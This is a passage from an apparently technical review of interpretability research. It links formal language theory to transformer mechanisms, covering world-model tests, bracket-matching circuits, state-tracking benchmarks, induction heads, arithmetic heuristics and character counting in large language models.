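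A linear map could recover these 36 states from the activations of all layers combined, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered states matched the distances between true belief states well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had evidently kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next symbol, and a researcher who looked only at the last layer would have missed them. A regression can't show whether the network used these distinctions.

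### Testing world models

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test networks using only their outputs. They define a world model as the states and transition rules behind the training data. Their compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies continuations that are allowed after one but not the other.

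They illustrate the need for such tests with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A "model" that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. The continuations that would show it doesn't track the board can be hundreds of moves long.

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as a map of 4,580 intersections. A perfect world model would score 1 on both of their tests.

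| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy for location | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths on a map with altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Even the network trained on random walks often failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, although a probe could identify the current intersection almost perfectly. Lower scores also went with less robustness to detours. When random legal detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced 75% of the turns.

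The low distinction scores for shortest-path networks may partly reflect their training data. The true map allows every legal route, including wasteful ones, but the training data contained no wasteful routes, so nothing in training would lead these networks to give them much probability. This explanation is less convincing for compression, where both prefixes have the same current intersection and the same destination.

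The scores also depend on a cutoff, since a continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives each step a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) objects to this ad hoc choice and proposes a test that avoids it. In this test, an opponent plays only legal chess moves, but picks those most likely to draw an illegal reply from the network. A single illegal reply proves the network hasn't learned the rules.

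None of the 24 networks passed. The ones trained on the most data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games, but the opponent could force an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on ten million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, the opponent succeeded in less than 40% of games, but this rose to 86% when the games started from positions reached by 60 random moves.

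Balogh and Jelasity also found that probes could often read the board correctly when the network was about to make an illegal move. They tried an opponent that picked moves to confuse the probe. For networks trained on the largest datasets, at least 80% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read. They conclude that the probed board has little causal connection to the move. But their evidence comes from the last layer, so the networks might still have used the board in earlier layers.

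Other replies consider whether different training would help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that attention removes the pressure to compress the past, since a network can always look it up again. They repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one, and an ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression. When they also trained the network to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token, the score rose to 0.71. Their compression measure differs somewhat from the original, so their 0.65 isn't strictly comparable with the original 0.50.

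Findings are less consistent for training a network to predict several tokens ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this improves compression on the Manhattan task, whereas Teoh and colleagues measured compression at 0.64, no better than with ordinary training.

### One language, many attention patterns

Wen and colleagues trained their transformers on the same bracket language with 31 live classes. They compared attention patterns on the same prefix across 40 random initializations, using the sum of squared differences between the entries of two patterns. All the networks were accurate, but the average difference was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

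Their theory explains how this is possible. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $u(b)$ be what bracket $b$ adds to the second layer's attention output, before normalization. To be optimal at every length, the network must satisfy, for every matching pair,

$$u(\text{opening}) + u(\text{closing}) = 0$$

The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard way to show that a language isn't regular. Inserting "[]" into a prefix doesn't change its Myhill–Nerode class. Suppose each inserted pair adds some nonzero vector $w$ to the attention output. After $\beta$ insertions, the output is $v + \beta w$, where $v$ comes from the rest of the prefix. Layer normalization rescales this to a fixed length, so with enough insertions only the direction of $w$ remains. The information about which bracket is still open was in $v$, so it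 is lost. The contributions of a matching pair must therefore cancel.

This condition allows almost any attention pattern. Even plain averaging satisfies it if matching brackets have opposite value vectors. In "([]", for example, the "[" and "]" cancel and only "(" remains. After any valid prefix, the remainder is a sum over the open brackets, each labelled with its type and depth. That sum identifies the Myhill–Nerode class, even though the attention map looks the same for every string.

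Looking only at attention would therefore mislead here, and looking at only one weight matrix can too. Wen and colleagues proved that, for any weight matrix you choose, you can prune a large random transformer into two networks that share that matrix but compute different functions. This is an existence proof about pruned random networks, so it doesn't show how often trained networks are this ambiguous.

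The balance condition predicted generalization better than the attention map did. Networks that violated the condition more did worse on prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Training networks to ignore nested pairs placed in front of a string reduced the violations and improved accuracy.

### Can several explanations pass the same tests?

More than one explanation can pass causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is the parity of two bits. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate values.

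They first searched for circuits that still compute XOR correctly when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85 and, on average, 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons. They then started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behave like the formulas' intermediate values when activations are swapped between inputs. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total. In further experiments, the number of explanations grew quickly with the network's width and fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once.

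The numbers are somewhat inflated, because the same formula in two sets of neurons counts as two incompatible explanations. Two bits also have only four combinations, so there are few inputs on which rival explanations could differ. A formal language provides as many test strings as needed, and the three methods for parity in the first section would produce different intermediate values on most of them. But Méloux and colleagues have a point that anyone who expects the ambiguity to go away in larger networks has to show it. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it correctly predicts what the network does and how to change it.

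Another advantage of formal languages is that we know exactly which inputs are equivalent, which we don't in ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examined networks trained to translate a language model's activations into readable features. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the sets of 20 most active features before and after the change overlapped by only 27% to 70% in the worst layer. But GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of such replacements, so some of the features may have changed because the model treated the sentences differently.

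### What a useful prediction has to specify

The recurrent recognizer is the best case for relying on classes. We know before training that it needs 32 distinguishable states to recognize the bracket language, whatever the optimizer or random seed, so an explanation with fewer states is incomplete.

The best argument against using class membership to limit the search is that neither kind of guarantee covers real transformers. They can postpone distinctions that a recurrent network has to store, and they are usually only approximately right, on inputs of limited length, where the impossibility theorems don't apply. I find this objection convincing against predictions based on the class alone, but it doesn't apply to predictions that also describe the architecture, as the balance condition shows.

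The third use, suggesting hypotheses, relies less on the theory. A class has known algorithms, and researchers can work out what each would look like inside a network, as Li, Guo and Andreas did with their patching signatures for state tracking. Class membership doesn't require a network to use any of these algorithms, so evidence for a hypothesis has to come from tests it could fail.

To be testable, a prediction about a network's mechanism has to specify the architecture, the range of input lengths, the training data, and whether the network recognizes strings or continues them. It also has to specify where in the network the relevant information is and what should happen when a researcher changes that information.

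The prefixes "([" and "[(" must be closed by "])" and ")]" respectively. In a recurrent network, replacing the whole state after "([" with the state after "[(" should change all later predictions, so that the network accepts ")]" and rejects "])". In a two-layer transformer that looks up the open bracket in its second layer, the same swap in that layer's output should change only the next prediction, from "]" to ")". If the next symbol is still "]", the transformer should then predict ")", because at the following position it looks up the open bracket in the original prefix again.

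## Do findings on toy tasks hold in large language models?

The limits of small transformers mostly persist in large language models, although models that write out their reasoning get much further before reaching them. Mechanisms carry over less reliably. Large models contain some of the mechanisms found in small networks, but on other tasks, such as adding two numbers, they use mechanisms that formal language theory didn't predict. Limits and mechanisms need to be tested separately, because two networks can fail on the same task for different reasons.

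### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether training on huge amounts of text removes the limits that theory predicts. In their retrieval tasks, a model reads a string and then a query symbol, and has to name a neighbour of that symbol. With the string "k b m b t" and the query "b", there are four possible questions:

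| Question | Answer | Is there a counting program? |
|---|---|---|
| What follows the first "b"? | m | Yes |
| What precedes the first "b"? | k | Yes |
| What follows the last "b"? | t | No |
| What precedes the last "b"? | m | No |

The programs are in a version of C-RASP that allows limited use of positions. Finding the last occurrence is the flip-flop problem again. If the query occurs only once, there is a program for each direction. There is a program for copying a string, forwards or backwards, only if no symbol repeats. The theory therefore predicts an effect of repetition but not of direction.

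Pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters didn't follow this pattern on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. Every model was better at identifying the symbol to the right than the one to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the wording of the instructions didn't cause it. The models copied strings with repeated symbols forwards almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task. They struggled to identify the neighbours of a first occurrence, which a program can do.

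On longer texts, errors appeared where the theory predicts. Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy about 500 tokens of randomized filler text in the style of "Lorem ipsum". They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places. In copies that were nearly right, errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens, where the current token alone doesn't determine the next one. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

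After fine-tuning, the results matched the theory. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task with inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Its accuracy stayed perfect on all six tasks that have a program and fell on all four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Pretraining had apparently affected which abilities a prompt could bring out, but not which ones would extend to longer inputs. The experiment covers only one model, small by current standards, and only the runs that fitted their training data.

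### Four levels of state tracking

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests all four rungs of the state-tracking ladder on matched problems. Each problem starts as a program that swaps variables and sometimes gives them new values. The researchers rewrite it for the easier levels but keep the same variables and the same positions for the assignments. Suppose x started at 20 and y at 41, they now hold 3 and 8, and the next step swaps them:

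| Level | What the program does at this step |
|---|---|
| General finite | Swaps x and y |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 and y = y + 95, modulo 100 |
| Aperiodic | x = 8 and y = 3 |
| R-trivial | x = 20 and y = 41, the initial values |

The problems have 2 to 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. Most of the models had to pick the final state from five options, so guessing scores 20%. The frontier models had to write the state themselves.

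| Models | R-trivial | Aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on the task | Learned, but fail on long inputs | Learned, but fail on long inputs | Fail on long inputs | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNets trained on the task | Accurate at every length | Accurate at every length | Accurate at every length | Learned, but fail on long inputs |
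| Pretrained Olmo 3 models, 7 billion parameters | Accurate | About 90%, falling with length | Not solved reliably | Chance at every length |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Strong | Strong | Chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens | Chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The networks in the top two rows had 275 million parameters and trained on 8 to 256 assignments. The Olmo row covers an ordinary transformer and a hybrid that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid can in principle express every level, but it also performed at chance on the hardest one, so having an architecture that can track state wasn't enough. Hybrids trained directly on StateBench behaved much like pure Gated DeltaNets.

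The overall order of difficulty fits the theory, but the transformers' failure on the easiest level doesn't. At that level, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so a network can ignore the order of events and copy the value from any line that mentions the variable. Even a transformer with fixed precision can express such tasks, and all of these tasks have counting programs. Yet transformers without positional encodings began to fail just beyond the training lengths, and those with rotary encodings, a standard kind, failed at about ten times those lengths. These failures don't refute the theorem on length generalization, because it concerns an idealized learner. But the existence of a counting program evidently doesn't guarantee that an ordinary transformer will still work on inputs 250 times as long as those it was trained on.

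Formatting had a large effect that the theory can't explain, because reformatting a problem doesn't change its monoid. StateBench presents the same problems in six formats, including code, instructions for spreadsheet cells, and statements about "special magic numbers" scattered through filler text. On the easiest level, small pretrained models were almost perfect with the magic numbers and close to chance with the spreadsheet. The scores for the Olmo models are their best across the six formats, so a single format chosen in advance could give much worse scores.

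The harder levels seem relevant to real programs. The researchers measured the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. The median share was 8% on the two easier levels and about 75% on the two harder ones. In CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, the share was very low for many programs and very high for many others.

### A thousand swaps in writing

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, obtained results that seem to contradict the last row of the table. Lee's documents place five people in five rooms, list up to 1,000 swaps between two people, and ask where everyone ends up. This is a version of the S5 word problem. Ten models each answered five documents with 1,000 swaps, under instructions not to run code:

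| Model | Documents solved, out of five |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

Five documents is a small sample. In one of them, everyone happened to end up where they started, so answering "nobody moved" every time would get one of the five right.

The successful models wrote long chains of reasoning. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at each length. Chain-of-thought theory predicts this linear growth. Qwen3.8-27B combined two reorderings of five items correctly in only 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning, but in 96 of 100 with it. The limits on fixed-depth transformers can't explain a failure on two reorderings, since there are only 14,400 possible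 pairs. The small transformers of Liu and colleagues handled sequences of 100 after training on the task, so the large model probably never learned to combine reorderings in a single pass.

The limit on output length explains part of the conflict with StateBench. When Lee ran 32,000-token StateBench problems with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 on the soluble level and ran out of tokens on the other 13. It had used about 25 tokens per swap on the room swaps, and at that rate the limit would allow only about 650 updates.

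The limit doesn't explain the results of the GPT-6 models. On the same soluble problems, GPT-6 Sol finished 28 of 30 but got only one right. With four times the limit and a higher reasoning setting, it got four right. GPT-6 Luna did equally badly on shorter problems and also failed all five of the longest room-swap documents. The Sol model that solved those documents was a later version, GPT-6.1. The tasks also differ. The room-swap documents always have five people and one sentence pattern, while StateBench varies the format and has up to 16 variables.

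Lee also tested reading updates separately from combining them. Seven of the models, including the four that had solved none of the longest documents, received 50 lines at a time and only had to list who swapped with whom. An ordinary program then combined the swaps. All seven models read every swap correctly, so the combined result was exact. This suggests that the models fail at combining swaps, although the short chunks also made it easier for them to keep their place. Models that could write and run code solved 24 to 30 of 30 StateBench problems. The limits therefore apply much less to systems with tools than to models working only in their own activations and text.

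### Chomsky's levels in older models

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* tested twelve models, mostly from 2025, on 115 tasks written in ordinary language. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 27.8% correct. These scores are a record of older models and not a guide to current ones. The pattern across levels is still of interest, because the paper concludes that performance is strictly stratified by the hierarchy. Its own figures don't support this:

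| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Other context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 21% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 7% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6% | 18% | 22% | 9% | 10% |

After the regular tasks, GPT-5 did better at each higher level. Each group has only 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task can change a score by several points. The tasks also differ in how much work they take. In one, the model must simulate a machine on the string "abba" and give the number of steps, the final state and how many there are of each of two kinds of mark. All four values must be right for the answer to count. A long simulation at a low level can easily be harder than a short one at a high level.

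### Heads that look right and left

Induction heads are the best example of a mechanism that small and large models share. Researchers discovered them in 2021 by examining networks, not by predicting them from formal theory. Theorists later used them to explain which strings a transformer can copy. Formal theory did help Veitsman and colleagues predict a mirror image, the anti-induction head.

Induction heads and anti-induction heads both rely on an earlier head that stores, at each position, the token before it. For the query "b" in "k b m", an induction head finds the position that stores "b" and outputs that position's own token, "m". An anti-induction head finds the position whose own token is "b" and outputs the token stored there, "k".

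Veitsman and colleagues found both induction and anti-induction heads in pretrained models. Removing the induction heads badly damaged forward copying and barely affected backward copying, and removing the anti-induction heads did the reverse. The anti-induction heads were weaker before fine-tuning, which would explain why the models were worse at retrieving the token to the left. A model trained on text probably gets more practice continuing repeated phrases than reversing them. The theory correctly predicted that both mechanisms are available, but their relative strength depended on the training data.

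### Brackets in a model trained on text

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) looked for a stack in Pythia-1B, a model trained on ordinary text and code. Given nested brackets of four types, the model predicted the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first in 86% of cases.

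The researchers assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. The first layer encodes the brackets, the next few layers update information about which ones are open, and heads in the middle and late layers read off which type of bracket has to close next. To test this account, they fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that represents what each place in a stack holds, and removed it from the outputs of the components that update the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

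Here researchers used the textbook machine to decide which quantities to look for, and the model depended on them. The experiment doesn't show that the model pushes and pops like a stack, because a network could store the same contents another way. Ji and colleagues also didn't identify this circuit using brackets in natural text, so it is unclear how much of the circuit the model uses when it reads code.

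The study also shows that a successful probe isn't always evidence of learning. A linear probe could read the nesting depth from the second layer before any training, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. For the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, $R^2$ started at 0.03 and reached 0.68 during training, which is evidence that the model learned something.

### Arithmetic without carrying

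In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the components of Llama 3 8B that matter for short problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all other components with their average activations, the correct answer kept 96% of its strength by their measure. They found nothing like the usual method for adding two numbers, which goes through the digits from right to left and carries a 1 when necessary.

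About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each important neuron was active, and classified 91% of these neurons as following simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, 158, but many small contributions together favour it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

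*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a more organized process for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. Together they can determine the exact answer, because if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them has the right last digit.

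In both accounts, the model combines partial information about the answer without carrying digits, but the accounts disagree about how much structure there is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Lindsey and colleagues describe paths with separate roles. Both could be right, since the two groups studied different models with different methods.

Formal theory predicted neither, and tokenization is one reason. Llama 3 8B encodes every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the usual algorithm works on. Two numbers up to 1,000 also allow only about a million possible additions, and a language class doesn't restrict how a network handles a finite set. A theory of addition on digit strings of any length might still predict what happens when the numbers no longer fit in single tokens, but these experiments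 didn't include numbers that large.

### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

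The model stores the count as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In those dimensions, the counts form a twisting curve a little like a helix. A straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count would use too much of the model's capacity. A linear probe could predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, and that result alone might have wrongly suggested that the counts lie on a straight line.

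Some attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. Each head responds strongly when the difference between the count and the width is in a particular range, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary separates words that fit on the line from words that don't.

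Interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters and replaced the model's representation of the count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions altered where the model broke the line. Deleting these dimensions substantially increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar position features in open models and reports that automatically generated labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

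Counting and comparing counts are the basic operations of C-RASP, so a researcher who knew the theory would have expected the model to manage the task and could have predicted the outline of this mechanism, which is two counts and a comparison. But C-RASP treats a count as a single number, so it gives no reason to expect a curve in six dimensions or a count that many heads assemble together. The lines were also short, so the model never had to find a line break thousands of tokens back, which should be the hard part according to the theory.

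### Permutations as Python code

Toy tasks can also be connected to language models by making a formal task look like ordinary training data. Siems and colleagues turned sequences of reorderings into transcripts of Python sessions. Commands such as "a, b = b, a" swap variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. If they revealed all of it, the network could ignore every earlier command. The network only has to predict the next token, as in normal language-model training.

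After fine-tuning on transcripts with 64 commands and five variables, Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, tracked simple swaps when print statements were frequent, but it quickly got worse as print statements became rarer. It didn't learn the task when each command could reorder all the variables at once. A DeltaNet with 280 million parameters, trained from scratch on such transcripts, learned the task and worked on longer transcripts in all five runs, provided its updates could have negative eigenvalues.

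This DeltaNet also contained the mechanism the theory describes, in which an update strength $\beta$ of 2 swaps two stored items. Only one head in the network, in layer 12, consistently set $\beta$ to 2. Restricting the range of $\beta$ in that head damaged state tracking, but restricting it in any other head in that layer made no difference. Few predictions in this field have been this precise about a number inside a network. The network had trained only on these transcripts, though, so the result doesn't show that a DeltaNet trained on ordinary code would develop such a head.

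Real code adds a difficulty that permutation tasks leave out, because a reader often can't tell what a command did. Suppose a program swaps a and b with probability one half and then prints a, which turns out to be unchanged. A network that keeps a probability for each of the two orders goes through these values:

$$(1, 0) \;\to\; \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) \;\to\; \left(\tfrac12, 0\right)$$

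The print statement rules out the second order, so the first should now have probability 1. Raising it to 1 requires dividing by the remaining total, which a linear update can't do because the divisor depends on the state. If the program repeats these two steps, the stored number halves each time and is below one in a million after 20 rounds. A non-linear recurrent network can rescale its state as it runs, but a linear one that tracks permutations perfectly may still fail to track the state of an ordinary program.

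### Why a mechanism may not carry over

A small network trained on one formal language can devote every component to it, whereas a large model's components serve many tasks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head in a small Pythia model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" after studying one narrow task. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may describe one of several things the head does, or something it does only on certain sentences.

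Large models can also spread one task over several components. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight first-layer attention heads together impaired bracket matching far more than the combined effects of removing each one separately. Researchers who test one component at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

Mixed training data can lead a model to handle equivalent tasks in different ways. Lee trained a small classifier to read updates from the activations of a 0.8-billion-parameter model in two of StateBench's formats. The classifier did no better than chance on the spreadsheet format, which it had not been trained on. Either the model represents the same update differently in spreadsheets, or the classifier had relied on details of the first two formats. Either way, researchers who find a mechanism in one format need to test it again in others.

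Ordinary text may also shift the difficulty from combining updates to recognizing them. In a formal task, each symbol specifies exactly what changes. Lee tested a four-billion-parameter model, trained for this task, on comments from software issue trackers, such as "moving this to the next release". It identified the recorded change in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for a method that guessed from how often each value occurs. Results about monoids don't help when the update in a comment is unclear.

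Theoretical predictions are weaker when inputs are bounded, but they are still useful. With a bounded input, a collection of rules can be enough for arithmetic, and a model can copy 50 symbols almost perfectly without a general method. But the errors in the 500-token copies show that a theoretical limit for strings of unbounded length can show up at quite ordinary lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that come naturally to language models, because models may have cleaner mechanisms for them than for the tasks that interest theorists. Their own study shows why starting from a hypothesis can be difficult. They first tried probing and patching and made little progress. They had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, but they realized this only after an automatic method had broken the activations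 into features.
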